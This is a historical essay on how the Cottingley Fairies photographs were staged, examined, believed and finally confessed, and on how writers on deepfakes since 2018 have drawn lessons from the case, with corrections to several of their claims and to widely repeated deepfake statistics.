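# The Cottingley Fairies photographs as a precedent for deception by AI-generated images

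## How the photographs were made and tested, 1917 to 1920

The Cottingley Fairies are five photographs that seem to show two cousins, Elsie Wright and Frances Griffiths, with fairies and a gnome. The cousins took them in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley in 1917 and 1920. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, presented the photographs in *The Strand* magazine as evidence of real fairies, and the cousins did not explain until the early 1980s that they had photographed drawings. Since 2018, writers on AI-generated images (pictures that a trained model computes, rather than ones taken with a camera) and on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, video or recordings that show a person doing or saying something they did not) have cited the case as an early example of the same readiness to believe fakes.

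The National Science and Media Museum, in *The story of the Cottingley Fairies shows that image manipulation is nothing new*, treats the case as part of the history of image manipulation. That description fits the prints the public saw better than what the girls did. For at least the first four pictures, the girls staged misleading scenes and left the photographs unaltered. A professional near London made the alterations later. Most of the people who tested the pictures were looking for darkroom or studio tricks.

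### The first picture

In the summer of 1917, Frances was nine and had recently arrived from South Africa to live with the Wrights while her father served in the war. According to Merrick Burrow, who curated Google Arts & Culture's *The Cottingley Fairies* from material at the University of Leeds, the pictures began after Frances was scolded for coming home with wet shoes. She said she went to the beck (the stream behind the house) to see fairies. Elsie backed her up and said she could prove it if her own father would lend them his camera.

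Elsie was fifteen or had just turned sixteen, depending on which day in July the picture was taken. She had never taken a photograph, but she had some training from the art college in Bradford. *The Coming of the Fairies* (Doyle, 1922) reprints an article in which her mother tells a reporter that Elsie had also spent a few months with a Bradford photographer, running errands and "spotting", or painting out specks on prints.

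Arthur Wright's camera was a Midg, an affordable box camera that took small glass plates. Ferguson (2024), in *Power at play in paranormal history*, describes an automatic magazine that let the owner take a dozen or more photographs without reloading. Arthur was conscious of the cost and loaded only one plate, so the girls had a single attempt.

Elsie copied the fairies from a book Frances owned, *Princess Mary's Gift Book*, a charity anthology from early in the First World War. It includes Alfred Noyes's poem "A Spell for a Fairy" with drawings by Claude A. Shepperson (several later accounts call him Arthur). Elsie changed little in Shepperson's dancing figures apart from adding wings. Doyle had contributed to the same volume, and the contents page lists his story "Bimbashi Joyce" at page 23, some eighty pages before the dancers. Hodder & Stoughton published the anthology and later published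 *The Coming of the Fairies*. By his own account, Doyle studied the photographs "long and earnestly" through a powerful lens, but he never mentions the resemblance in his discussion of them.

Elsie then made cut-outs of fairies drawn on card or paper, which were held up with hatpins. Mysterious Times (2024) adds that she used sharp tailor's scissors belonging to Frances's mother, a tailoress, and that the girls pinned the figures to a bank of earth. Frances stood behind the bank and looked at the camera, with Elsie about four feet away. In a memoir that Ferguson quotes, Frances recalled making sure that Elsie "did everything exactly as father did". The family later said the exposure was a fiftieth of a second, at about three o'clock on a hot, bright afternoon. Afterwards the girls dropped the cut-outs into the beck and went home, having been out for less than an hour.

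Arthur developed the plate that evening, producing a glass negative from which prints could be made. Elsie squeezed into the darkroom with him and called out to Frances that the fairies were on the plate. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies* reports that her father asked her what the "bits of paper" were, and that both sets of parents searched the girls' rooms for scraps and found none. Arthur, the first adult to see the picture, had correctly suspected within minutes that the fairies were paper, but he had no physical evidence to prove it.

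In September the girls borrowed the camera again. This time Frances took the picture, which shows Elsie on the grass holding out a hand to a gnome about a foot high. It came out badly underexposed, and Arthur refused to lend the camera after that. Elsie later told a visitor that other attempts had partly failed, and nobody kept those plates.

### From the family to the lecture hall

Elsie's mother, Polly, was interested in theosophy, a religious movement that taught hidden spiritual evolution and accepted nature spirits such as fairies. The photographs became known outside the family when she mentioned them at a Theosophical meeting in Bradford. Ferguson, following the photography historian Geoffrey Crawley, dates the talk to January 1920. The Psi Encyclopedia dates it to the summer of 1919 and says the prints went on to a Theosophical conference in Harrogate that autumn. Either way, they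 reached Edward Gardner, a London lecturer on the executive committee of the Theosophical Society, in early 1920.

Gardner already believed in fairies when he began looking into the photographs. "I know quite well that fairies exist," he wrote to Polly Wright in a letter quoted in *Sir Arthur and the Fairies* (Losure, 2013), and he asked her for more photographs before he had met anyone in the family. But he sensibly asked for the original negatives too. Two plates came by post, and he cycled to Harrow to show them to Harold Snelling, a photographer with about thirty years' experience.

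Snelling pronounced the photographs genuine, then worked on them. By Gardner's account, he made a positive from each negative, to leave the originals untouched, and used the positives to make new negatives, "intensified" so that they would print better. Intensifying ordinarily means strengthening a weak image with chemicals. Crawley concluded that Snelling went well beyond this with the first picture and considerably retouched it before publication. Retouching means altering a negative or print by hand after the exposure. Gardner told Doyle that the Wrights had enclosed a note asking him to improve the plates. Crawley found this a little odd, since at that stage Gardner had presumably asked only to inspect them.

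In 1978, Joe Cooper, the researcher who later drew a confession from the cousins, came across a print that Elsie had given to a childhood friend sixty years before. *A.C.D. and The Cottingley Fairies* (Cooper, 1989) compares this print, in which the fairies are blurred, with the published version, in which they are crisp. Readers of *The Strand* therefore saw a reworked copy, accompanied by a statement from the man who had reworked it that the negatives were untouched. The statement referred to the original negatives, which had not been retouched.

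### What each examiner answered

Doyle heard of the photographs in May 1920, while gathering material for an article on fairies. He was the best-known British advocate of spiritualism, the belief that the dead survive and can communicate with the living. He and Gardner agreed that Gardner would deal with the family while Doyle examined the evidence and wrote it up. The opinions they collected that summer are easy to misread because the people who gave them were not all answering the same question.

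Snelling gave the strongest endorsement, writing that the negatives were "entirely genuine, unfaked photographs of single exposure, open-air work", with movement in the fairy figures and "no trace whatever of studio work involving card or paper models". He also described them as straightforward photographs of whatever had been in front of the camera. Most of these claims concern the plate, and he was right about it. Nobody had combined two scenes on one plate (a double exposure) or painted anything in. But a plate cannot show whether the thing in front of the lens was alive. Snelling correctly saw that the figures had moved, but wrongly inferred that they were alive. Cooper explains that a slight breeze blows constantly between the banks of the beck, and it stirred the paper.

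Gardner did consider whether the fairies were paper figures. Trinity College's *Fake News*, a project on the history of disinformation, describes him as treating the absence of retouching as proof and dismissing the possibility that an unretouched photograph could show a faked scene. But in July 1920 he went back to Harrow and pressed Snelling specifically on paper and cardboard figures. Snelling showed him other negatives for comparison. "I do not pretend to follow all his points," Gardner told Doyle, but he accepted Snelling's conclusion.

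Doyle took the negatives himself to Kodak's offices in Kingsway. (Some later accounts have Kodak examining the improved prints, which would have been a weaker test.) Two of the company's experts could not find "any evidence of superposition, or other trick". They added that they could fake similar pictures themselves if they used all their skill and equipment, and they declined to certify the photographs as genuine. Their finding therefore covered only whether the plates bore marks of a known trick. Doyle thought the refusal technically reasonable but complained that it resembled an old argument against spiritualists, that because a conjurer can imitate an effect, anyone who produces it must be conjuring.

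Ilford, another photographic manufacturer, reported "some evidence of faking", though the podcast Skeptoid gives the word as "tampering". Doyle doesn't name Ilford in his account of these consultations, but he may be referring to it when he mentions a company "which it would be cruel to name" that called the picture a worthless fake because the background consisted of theatrical properties. The company was right that the picture was fake but wrong about the background. When Gardner visited Cottingley in July, he found the bank and the waterfall exactly where the photograph showed them, took pictures of the spot, and felt justified in dismissing the company's whole opinion.

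Doyle also showed the prints to Sir Oliver Lodge, a physicist and psychical researcher who sympathised with his wider beliefs, in the hall of the Athenaeum, a London club. Lodge thought they were fake, and suggested that someone had photographed a troupe of Californian classical dancers and superimposed them on an English landscape. Doyle answered that such a trick would be entirely beyond "two children of the artisan class", but Lodge remained unconvinced. Doyle's answer was a reasonable objection to Lodge's theory, since combining two photographs convincingly takes practice, but it did not rule out cut-out figures held up with hatpins.

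Kenneth Styles, whom Doyle regarded as an authority on fairies, raised objections in a letter. He disliked the fairies' Parisian hairstyles, and he noticed that the dancers were sharp while the waterfall behind them had blurred enough to suggest an exposure of a second or more. (Doyle's book attributes the letter to a "Mr. Lancaster", but Doyle credited a sentence from it to Styles when writing to Gardner, so they are evidently the same man.) The natural reading is that the dancers were standing still. Styles instead passed on a message from his spirit guide about a short, fair man with a studio full of cameras, whom Gardner recognised as Snelling. By Gardner's account, the prints Doyle was showing people came from Snelling's new negatives, though Cooper believed they were the earlier, blurred prints. If Gardner was right, some of the sharpness that bothered Styles may have been Snelling's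 work.

Gardner and Doyle counted the three professional verdicts, from Snelling, Kodak and Ilford, as two to one in favour. That count treats Kodak's failure to find a trick as a finding that there was none. It also omits Illingworth, a plate manufacturer that declined to testify and said it could produce a similar negative by clever studio painting and modelling. Gardner's private summary to Doyle was much fairer. He wrote that, Snelling apart, the position was that studio work could produce such a photograph and that the negatives contained no positive evidence of it. Retellings still err in both directions. The Victorian Web says Kodak's people thought the pictures genuine, while Skeptoid says no photography expert would certify them, which leaves out Snelling's verdict.

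Warlow, in *Cottingley's Scientific Fairies and Enchanting Technology*, argues that people were so focused on proving the photographs real or technically doctored that they missed the possibility of a fake made without photographic technology. This is mostly true of the professionals, but other people did think of it. Warlow found a letter in which a sixteen-year-old suggested cardboard cut-outs to Gardner in 1920. Doyle also considered cut-outs in his book, but he ruled them out because he doubted that a teenage girl could have managed the deception. He wrote that if her father was honest, Elsie "could only have done it by cut-out images", which would have to be exquisite, varied, hidden from her parents and able to give an expert the impression of motion. He thought this "a large order".

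Gardner had tested that estimate. He knew Elsie could draw, so he asked her for some fairies, and he judged the results "entirely uninspired" and nothing like those in the photograph. Anyone with something to hide could have passed this test by deliberately drawing badly. Losure notes that several of Elsie's watercolours were hanging in the house at the time.

### The marked plates

Doyle wrote in the *Strand* article that he would want the result repeated before a disinterested witness to remove "the last faint shadow of doubt." The girls took more photographs in August 1920, but no such witness was present.

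The expert checks had given no clear answers, according to the Science Museum Group's *Cottingley Fairies*, so Gardner sought more evidence. He arranged for Frances, who had moved to Scarborough, to spend part of her holidays in Cottingley, and each girl received a Cameo, a folding camera that was lighter than the Midg and still simple to use. The plates came from Illingworth, which had marked them privately and, Gardner said, independently of him. The girls did not know about the marks. Gardner and Doyle said there were 24 plates, but Crawley found a letter of August 1920 in which Gardner told Elsie he was sending six dozen, and another in which Polly Wright confirmed that they had arrived. Ferguson suspects that the men may have understated the number because three successes out of a possible 72 would look less impressive than three out of 24.

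Polly's letter to Gardner describes how the test went. On the Thursday the mist cleared after dinner. "I went to my sisters to tea and left them to it," she wrote, and when she got back the girls had two pictures with fairies on. On the Saturday they took several more, but only one had anything on it, "and it's a queer one, we can't make it out". Elsie had loaded the plates, and Arthur developed them the next day. The letter is dated 22 August, but Gardner later put the sessions on the 26th and 28th, so they cannot both be right. Losure adds that Elsie had prepared two new cut-outs before Frances came, one for each girl to pose with.

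The returned negatives bore Illingworth's marks, which showed that they were the plates that had been sent out and not substitutes, such as plates an accomplice had exposed in a studio. The marks could not reveal a staged scene, because photographing a cut-out leaves the mark on the plate unchanged. They could not even rule out double exposure, since a marked plate can be exposed twice. Ferguson holds that the Saturday picture was made this way, although the cousins never agreed about it. Because the family loaded, exposed and developed the plates themselves, the marks were the only control.

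No investigator saw any of the five pictures taken. Gardner visited the village, but Doyle never did. Elsie told a reporter, whose article Doyle reprinted, that the fairies would not come out if anybody else was there. Doyle had run a stricter test in 1919, when he went to Crewe to investigate William Hope, who claimed to photograph the dead. According to Ferguson, Doyle brought a sealed packet of his own plates, opened it in Hope's darkroom, marked the plates, put them in the carrier and developed them himself. At Cottingley he left these steps to two girls and a father he had not met.

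Gardner took the new negatives straight to Harrow. Snelling found the same proofs of genuineness as before and said the Saturday picture could not possibly have been faked. Illingworth's staff, who had been unwilling to testify in July, now agreed with Snelling, which somewhat surprised Gardner. Doyle received the prints in Melbourne, where he was lecturing, and wrote that any remaining doubts he had about the girls' honesty were "completely overcome".

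In August 1921 the girls spent another fortnight together, this time with a cine camera and a stereoscopic camera. The stereoscopic camera takes two views from slightly different positions, so it might well have revealed that a fairy was flat. It rained almost constantly, and they produced no pictures.

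## Who believed the photographs, and how the truth came out, 1920 to 1988

*The Strand* published the two 1917 photographs in its Christmas number on 25 November 1920, under the headline "Fairies Photographed: An Epoch-Making Event". The issue sold out within days. Doyle gave the family false names, so Elsie became Iris, Frances became Alice, and the Wrights became the Carpenters of Dalesby.

The article was more guarded than its headline, and Doyle claimed only a strong prima facie case. But he also predicted that belief in fairies would jolt "the material twentieth-century mind" out of its ruts and make the message of spiritualism easier to accept. In a private letter to Gardner from Melbourne that October, he went further, suggesting that wise entities "from the other side" had opened a new line of attack on materialism and recalling that séances had promised a visible sign.

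He was less ambitious before and after. *The Evidence for Fairies* (Conan Doyle, 1921), his second *Strand* article, appeared in March 1921 with two of the three new pictures, but he had written the text before he knew of any photographs. It relies on witnesses, including his three children, who each said they had seen a single small figure. It describes the connection between fairies and his writing on the human soul as "slight and indirect". In the preface to his book, dated March 1922, he wrote that fairies had nothing to do with spiritualism and that he would be sorry if the episode weakened his arguments for it.

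### Why Doyle trusted the girls

After Kodak declined to certify the pictures, Doyle decided that the inquiry must depend on "the character and surroundings of the children". He relied on Gardner's report that the father was frank and puzzled and that the family wanted no money. He also thought the girls incapable of such tricks, partly because of their class, as he had told Lodge, and partly because he doubted that a little village had the equipment and skill to fool the best experts in London.

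Elsie had left school at thirteen to work, and was nineteen when she and Frances took the second set of pictures. Ferguson lists jobs at a photographic studio, a jeweller's and Sharpe's Christmas card factory, where she did colouring. Frances remembered her bringing drawings of mannequins home from the jeweller's every night. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, Elsie also made composite pictures in a photographic laboratory, though her mother mentioned only errands and spotting. Her mother told a *Daily Express* reporter in December 1920 that Elsie had often painted scenes with fairies as a child (*Photographs of "Fairies"*, 1920).

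Doyle knew about the jeweller's designs and admitted that they "demanded caution", but he set them aside because of Elsie's frank nature and her poor result in Gardner's drawing test. Three of her fairy watercolours survive in the museum in Bradford, but Doyle's book reproduces none of them. Kellem (2026), in *Behind the 'Fake' Photos*, blames sexism for the misjudgement, while Ferguson puts more weight on class and on the men's habit of calling both girls children. Both explanations fit what Doyle wrote better than the popular one, that he was mad with grief. His son Kingsley died in 1918, but Ferguson points out that Doyle had announced his belief in spiritualism in 1916 and had attended séances since the 1880s.

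Frances later thought that Doyle stayed away from Cottingley because he had guessed that the fairies were cut-outs. His private letter to Gardner from Melbourne counts against this, because in it he wrote, "You and I needed no confirmation."

### Critics and believers

The *Daily Express* put the story on its front page on the day of publication, in *Photographs of Fairies?* (1920). Gardner told the paper that the girls had since taken more photographs "under absolute test conditions". This was untrue, as nobody had watched them. In an interview that *The Press* of New Zealand printed as *Photographs of Fairies* (1920), Doyle said he would be very interested if the British public could pick a hole in the evidence.

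Several people questioned the photographs. The novelist Maurice Hewlett pointed out in *John o' London's Weekly* that a snapshot of a running horse or man never looks like a painting of one, because it freezes a single instant. The fairies held the graceful poses that illustrators use for dancing, so he concluded that they were not moving. He added that a child with real fairies dancing in front of her would have looked at them and not at the camera. Gardner and Doyle gave the kind of answers that could explain away any oddity in the pictures. Gardner replied that fairies have no skeletons and might always look graceful, and that Frances found cameras more novel than fairies. Doyle told photographers who objected to the shadows that fairy bodies glow faintly.

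The London paper *Truth* argued in January 1921 that explaining the photographs required "a knowledge of children", not of the occult. It also begged Elsie to finish her fun and tell the public how she had done it.

John Hall-Edwards, a pioneer of medical X-rays, came closest to explaining how the photographs were made. He suggested in the *Birmingham Weekly Post* that someone could have pasted fairies onto an existing photograph and photographed the result, or could have mounted the figures on cardboard, cut them out and placed them close to the sitter. The girls had used the second method, with hatpins to hold up the figures, a detail he did not mention. He also noted that Elsie had drawn fairies for years. Gardner answered that two children could not produce such a fake in half an hour, but they could have done the drawing and cutting beforehand.

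On the other side, the educational reformer Margaret McMillan marvelled that "these dear children" had received such a gift. The novelist Henry De Vere Stacpoole told Gardner to look at the girls' faces, which he said had a truth no forger could imitate. Like Doyle, both were judging the girls more than the photographs. H. A. Staddon, whose hobby was photographic fakes, examined the pictures under eleven headings, including lighting, focus and texture, and put the chance that they were authentic at 80 per cent or more. In Wakefield, a sceptical lantern operator changed his mind when he saw a picture greatly enlarged on a screen and could find no scissor marks. If this was one of the 1917 pictures, the clean edges may have come from Snelling's retouching.

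Believers in the supernatural did not all support Doyle. He wrote that his "most earnest critics" were spiritualists, who feared that fairies would complicate their own case. According to the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, psychical researchers never found the Cottingley case credible. The society has an interest in saying so, but Lodge's reaction supports the claim. Kellem quotes a writer in the *Occult Review* who in 1922 preferred "to keep an open mind".

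### How many people believed

Nobody counted how many people believed the photographs. Doyle, who was hoping for support, found the press "cautious but not unsympathetic". A *Westminster Gazette* reporter who went to Yorkshire in January 1921 wrote that everyone he asked about the fairies curtly dismissed them as untrue, though he also heard of neighbours who accepted the story because they trusted Elsie. Warlow describes early opinion as less clear-cut than the case's present reputation suggests, and mentions letters to Gardner and Doyle from around the world. Sage (2021), in *Photographing Fairies*, judges that most people saw the pictures as charming trick photography, while a significant number believed them. The evidence probably doesn't allow a closer estimate.

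No survey or count supports the common claim that the pictures fooled "millions". The magazine sold out, and Ferguson reports that Doyle's book became a best-seller within a week, but people could have bought either out of curiosity or to laugh at it. In *Sir Arthur's Little Friends, The Fairies*, a *New-York Tribune* article, Ross (1922) was surprised that the creator of Sherlock Holmes believed in fairies at all.

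### Who made money

Prints went on public sale on 10 January 1921 at 2s 6d each. Ferguson, drawing on Crawley, reports that Snelling received a third of the retail price of each half-plate print, and that Doyle and Gardner divided the rest. Doyle pressed for a larger share because the whole exercise depended on his article.

Arthur Wright had given the rights away and refused payment, which Doyle and Gardner cited as evidence of the family's honesty. Elsie lost her job at Sharpe's because people kept coming to interview her, and possibly also because she refused to let the firm put one of the photographs on a Christmas card.

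### Denials and confessions

In August 1921 Gardner brought in Geoffrey Hodson, a clairvoyant, to check what the girls said they could see. Doyle's book prints Hodson's notes under the pseudonym "Mr. Sergeant". They describe wood elves, a brownie and couples waltzing by moonlight, and record many sightings by Elsie and Frances, who later said they had only played along. Mysterious Times reports that many years later Elsie looked at a photograph from the visit and said, "Look at that, fed up with fairies!"

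Public interest then faded, and both women married and lived abroad for a time. In 1966 a *Daily Express* reporter traced Elsie, who said the fairies might have been figments of her imagination and left open the possibility that she had photographed her thoughts. She gave the same account on the BBC's *Nationwide* in 1971. In 1976 Austin Mitchell interviewed both cousins for Yorkshire Television, and they agreed that "a rational person doesn't see fairies" but denied fabricating the pictures.

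Elsie later said, in an account Ferguson quotes, that she had already tried to sell the story of "this longest ever practical joke" to Sotheby's in 1972, hoping to surprise Frances with a cheque. Sotheby's turned it down because it dealt only in "very ancient documents".

In 1978 the magician and sceptic James Randi and his colleagues used computer enhancement to examine the photographs and reported that strings held up the fairies. They were right that the photographs were fake but apparently wrong about the strings, because the girls had used hatpins.

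Crawley, who edited the *British Journal of Photography*, tested what the girls' cameras could do and concluded that the cameras could not have taken pictures as sharp as the published ones. His ten-part series began on 24 December 1982 and ran into spring 1983. The cousins had already confessed to Joe Cooper before it began. Mysterious Times dates Frances's admission to late 1981 and Elsie's to mid-1982.

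Cooper's article, "Cottingley: At Last the Truth", appeared in issue 117 of *The Unexplained*. Sources disagree on whether it came out in 1982 or 1983, but Ferguson's date of December 1982 is better supported. Even the Psi Encyclopedia lists the article under 1982, though it places the admissions in 1983. The 1983 date may come from the newspapers, since *The Times* covered the story in April of that year. Cooper published Frances's account without her permission, and according to Strange History (2011) both women then cut off contact with him.

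On 17 February 1983 Elsie sent Crawley a nine-page letter explaining how and why she had made the pictures. She wrote that the fairies were entirely her own "jocular brain-child".

### The fifth picture

The cousins agreed that the first four pictures were fakes but disagreed about the fifth, taken on a Saturday in August 1920. It shows filmy figures and a shape like a cocoon among tall grasses, with neither girl in view. Frances insisted until her death in 1986 that it was genuine. She remembered a wet afternoon when Elsie had nothing prepared, and said that she saw fairies "building up in the grasses" and just aimed the camera. Elsie said it was a fake like the others, and each cousin claimed to have taken it.

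In a letter to *The Times* in April 1983, Crawley proposed that the picture was an accidental double exposure of cut-outs standing in the grass. If each girl had photographed them in turn on the same plate, the solid card would look transparent, and both women could sincerely remember taking the picture. An accident would also explain why the picture puzzled the family at the time.

Crawley's theory does not fully reconcile the cousins' accounts, because it requires cut-outs and Frances did not remember any. It is still by far the most likely explanation. The picture Snelling had been most sure about was probably the result of a mistake by the girls.

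Frances also maintained that she had seen real fairies when she was alone at the beck, and that they looked little like the ones in the photographs. Some retellings, including Kellem's, attribute this belief to both women. But Elsie wrote in her letter that the fairies had no basis in reality, and Trinity College reports that she never believed in them.

### Why they kept quiet, and whether it was a hoax

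In her letter, Elsie writes that she and Frances kept quiet out of pity. The newspapers were mocking Doyle, who had lost his son, so the two agreed to say nothing until he and Gardner had both died. She may have confused events from different years, since the cartoon she mentions, of Doyle with his head in a cloud, appeared in *Punch* in 1926. Pity for the two men cannot explain the later denials, because Doyle died in 1930 and Gardner in 1969, before the *Nationwide* and Yorkshire Television interviews. For this period, Elsie mentions Frances's reluctance to disenchant her granddaughter. In a 1985 television interview, Elsie gave embarrassment as the reason, saying that with "two village kids and a brilliant man like Conan Doyle", they could only keep quiet. Frances said that she had hated the photographs since she was sixteen, when Gardner wanted her to sit beside him on the platform at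 a Theosophical meeting.

Ferguson argues that "hoax" is the wrong word for the episode, and she objects to a museum panel headed "The Greatest Photographic Hoax". In her account, the girls made a private family joke, and two men of higher social rank took it over. The men controlled the pictures, profited from them and sent expensive cameras that left the family feeling indebted. Frances recalled that her aunt Polly then kept pressing for more photographs, to give the men better value for their money.

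This is persuasive about 1917, when the girls sought no publicity, but less so about what followed. In 1920 Elsie prepared new cut-outs for men who wanted evidence of real fairies. In January 1921 she told the *Westminster Gazette* that she had first seen fairies in 1915, and that summer both girls described more of them to Hodson. Frances was only twelve when they took the second set, and both girls were under real pressure, but they knowingly misled people who had asked them in earnest. Elsie's approach to Sotheby's also shows that she was willing to reveal the trick in 1972, four years before she denied it again on television. "Hoax" is a fair description of what the cousins took part in from August 1920, although Doyle and Gardner did far more to spread it. The word is misleading if it implies that the cousins set out to fool the public.

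## What writers on deepfakes have used the case to argue, 2018 to 2026

Deepfakes first attracted wide notice in late 2017, as pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Less than a year later, a writer compared them with the Cottingley Fairies, and journalists, museums and computer scientists have since done the same. Some cite the photographs to calm readers and others to alarm them, and several get a fact of the case wrong in a way that matters to their argument.

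### Fooled once by each new medium

In September 2018 an article in The Conversation, republished by The Next Web (2018), described deepfakes as the latest in a line of new media that had each confused their first audiences. Besides the fairies, it listed the Lumière brothers' film of an arriving train, which reportedly sent people running from the screen in 1895, and the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. Its most recent example was *The Truth About Marika*, a 2007 Swedish production about a missing woman, which part of the audience took for news. The article argued that such deceptions work only while a medium is new, because audiences then learn to tell fact from fiction and "don't get caught out twice". The writer suggested that fears about deepfakes might therefore be overstated, but conceded that this time the fakes could become impossible to tell from real recordings.

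BBC Radio 4's *The Long View* covered the case on 3 March 2026. Jonathan Freedland presented the episode, with Merrick Burrow, who had curated the Leeds exhibition on the affair, and Marianna Spring, the BBC's disinformation specialist. The BBC's summary describes photography at the time as a new "truth machine" and concludes that "every era over-trusts its latest representational technology before learning its limits". Discovery UK's *The Cottingley Fairies: A First Deep Fake in History?* (2024) likewise calls photography "nascent" in 1917.

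Photography and faked photographs had both been around for more than seventy years when the Cottingley pictures were taken. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) draws on the work of the historian Mia Fineman to show how early faking began. By the 1850s photographers were exhibiting retouched pictures, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out of their shows. Trick postcards later became popular, including one of a hunter in Iowa shooting rabbits the size of elephants.

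The public had also had a scare about fake photographs 48 years before the first Cottingley picture. William Mumler, an American photographer, exposed the plate more than once to produce portraits in which spirits seemed to appear beside the sitter. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The newspaper's column imagined a picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a young woman's embrace, and worried that fakes would damage private reputations and confuse future historians. These concerns closely resemble those about deepfakes today.

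Mumler's spirit photographs do not seem to have taught audiences to be wary, since William Hope was still offering people photographs of their dead in 1919. The alarm also returned in 1985, when the *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored photograph of a UFO on its cover and announced that digital retouching meant "the end of photography as evidence of anything". The Conversation describes the fairies as pictures that some people believed in for over six decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that audiences grow sceptical once the novelty has gone.

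The idea that people in 1920 trusted whatever a camera produced also fits Doyle badly. He took the negatives to Kodak because he knew that photographers could fake them, but he doubted that two village girls could. Cameras cheap enough for a family like the Wrights were fairly recent, and the argument would fit the record much better if it were about placing too much trust in amateurs rather than in cameras.

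### How much skill a fake needs

Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, report on a one-day AI policy workshop held at Google in October 2023. In their section on detecting AI output, they recall how commercial photographers altered pictures in the darkroom to earn more from their stock of negatives, "young photographers" fooled part of the public with cardboard fairies, and Stalin's retouchers falsified history. They argue that generative AI is new in that it lowers the skill and resources needed to make a convincing fake, so more people can make them and on a larger scale. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that only experts in photo editing and computer-generated imagery could once make fake content.

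The Cottingley case disproves the stronger version of the claim and is an awkward example for the weaker one, because Elsie had never taken a photograph before and needed only a borrowed camera, card, hatpins and a book to copy from.

Elsie could draw, and a professional sharpened the first picture before the public saw it, but the girls' choice of subject helped them most. Nobody knows what a fairy looks like, so nobody could show that the pictures were inaccurate. Faking a known person was far harder. In 1871 the Paris photographer Eugène Appert set out to show atrocities by the Communards, the radicals who had briefly governed the city. According to Habgood-Coote, he photographed the streets, photographed actors in suitable poses, replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards, and then painted and retouched the result. An image model can now produce an equivalent picture from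 a typed request.

The scale also differs. The cousins made five pictures in just over three years. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes an investigation by Canada's privacy commissioner into sexualised deepfakes generated with X Corp. and xAI tools. The commissioner cited news estimates of more than 6,000 such images an hour by 8 January 2026 but declined to settle on an exact volume.

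Deepfakes have become easy to make only recently. In 2023 Habgood-Coote objected that a good deepfake video required a large set of images, knowledge of the software's quirks and a lot of computing power. He cites a journalist who spent two weeks and $552 making one in 2019. In February 2026 the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* described tools that need "little to no technical expertise". The argument that fakery now takes less skill holds for pictures of real people and for the number of fakes people can make, but even before these tools existed, an unskilled person could make a convincing picture of something nobody had ever seen.

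### Doyle's fame and the wish to believe

In the University of Huddersfield's *Dr Merrick Burrow discusses Cottingley Fairies hoax on Radio 4*, Burrow argues that Doyle's fame and standing turned a "family prank into a global cause célèbre". He sees a striking similarity to deepfake technology, which has gone from novelty filters on social media to fuelling online conspiracy theories.

The historical half of this argument is sound and has better support than any other lesson drawn from the case. The photographs remained a family puzzle for more than two years, then reached the whole country within months of Doyle hearing about them. Doyle was not the first to spread them. Gardner was using copies in his London lectures by May 1920, according to Google Arts & Culture, but each lecture reached only a roomful of people.

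The comparison with modern filters is looser. Filters became more dangerous because the technology improved and more people used it for other ends, whereas at Cottingley the technology stayed the same and a famous man vouched for the photographs. A closer parallel would be a prominent person passing on a fake. *Deepfaking it* (2023), a news story about the coming American election, mentions a clip that was still on Donald Trump Jr's Twitter page after CNN had identified it as a deepfake.

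Spring observed that deepfakes often have obvious technical flaws and succeed because they confirm what the viewer already wants to believe. Tom May reports this in Digital Camera World's *What this 109-year-old deepfake can teach us about spotting AI photos today*, published the week after the broadcast. He builds on it by advising readers to ask, before looking for signs of fakery, whether they or other people want the image to be real. He thinks the answer will tell them more than any detection tool.

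Wanting to believe explains a good deal about Doyle and Gardner, who both believed in fairies before they had any evidence from Cottingley, but less about other people. Lodge shared many of Doyle's hopes and still thought the pictures were fake. Snelling endorsed them because he misread some movement, a mistake that didn't depend on wanting fairies to exist. The explanation also doesn't cover every AI fake. In 2023, fact-checkers had to deal with a synthetic picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, and it is hard to say what wish would have led people to believe it.

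Another weakness of May's advice is that people also want true things to be true. Noticing a wish to believe a picture is therefore a reason to check it, but does not show whether the picture is real. Doyle knew that he needed a disinterested witness but went ahead without one.

May also rests part of his case on the claim that Kodak and Snelling were looking for darkroom tricks and that neither considered cut-outs in front of the lens. This is wrong about Snelling, whose written opinion ruled out card and paper models by name. May is also wrong that Doyle commissioned Snelling, since Gardner had found him first. Kodak's people may not have thought of cut-outs, but they refused to certify the pictures, so the claim in the magazine's caption that they "were taken in" is unfair.

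The correction changes the lesson of the case, because Snelling considered the right explanation and rejected it on poor evidence. An examiner with a complete list of possible tricks can still make that mistake. May, however, concludes that fakers stay ahead of the methods for catching them, and that examiners look only for the faults they already know.

The second claim, that Doyle "never knew" that Snelling had adjusted the photographs, is too strong. Gardner had told Doyle of the Wrights' request to improve the plates, so Doyle knew that somebody might have worked on the prints, though he may well not have known how much Snelling had changed them.

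### Where the eight million came from

The BBC's summary of the programme also puts the number of deepfakes shared online at about 500,000 in 2023 and eight million by 2025. May repeats these figures, which were originally forecasts.

In 2023, DeepMedia, a company that develops tools for detecting synthetic media, estimated that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes would be shared on social media that year, according to *Deepfaking it*.

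The figure of eight million deepfakes appears without a source in a UK government case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, which reads "a projected eight million will be shared in 2025". Biometric Update's *UK government declares deepfakes 'greatest challenge of the online age'* dates the case study to February 2025, before the year's deepfakes could have been counted. In a press release of 5 February 2026, the government wrote that eight million "are estimated to have been shared". In another case study, it stated without qualification that eight million "were shared".

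Other writers credit the figure to the security firm DeepStrike. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) calls it DeepStrike's estimate and adds that annual growth was "nearing 900%", while Salivio (2026), in *Deepfake boom fuels relentless wave of celebrity scams*, says DeepStrike "projected" the figure. It is unclear who produced it first. The growth rate is wrong, because a rise from half a million to eight million in two years is sixteenfold, or fourfold each year, which is annual growth of 300 per cent. Growth of 900 per cent a year would have produced fifty million.

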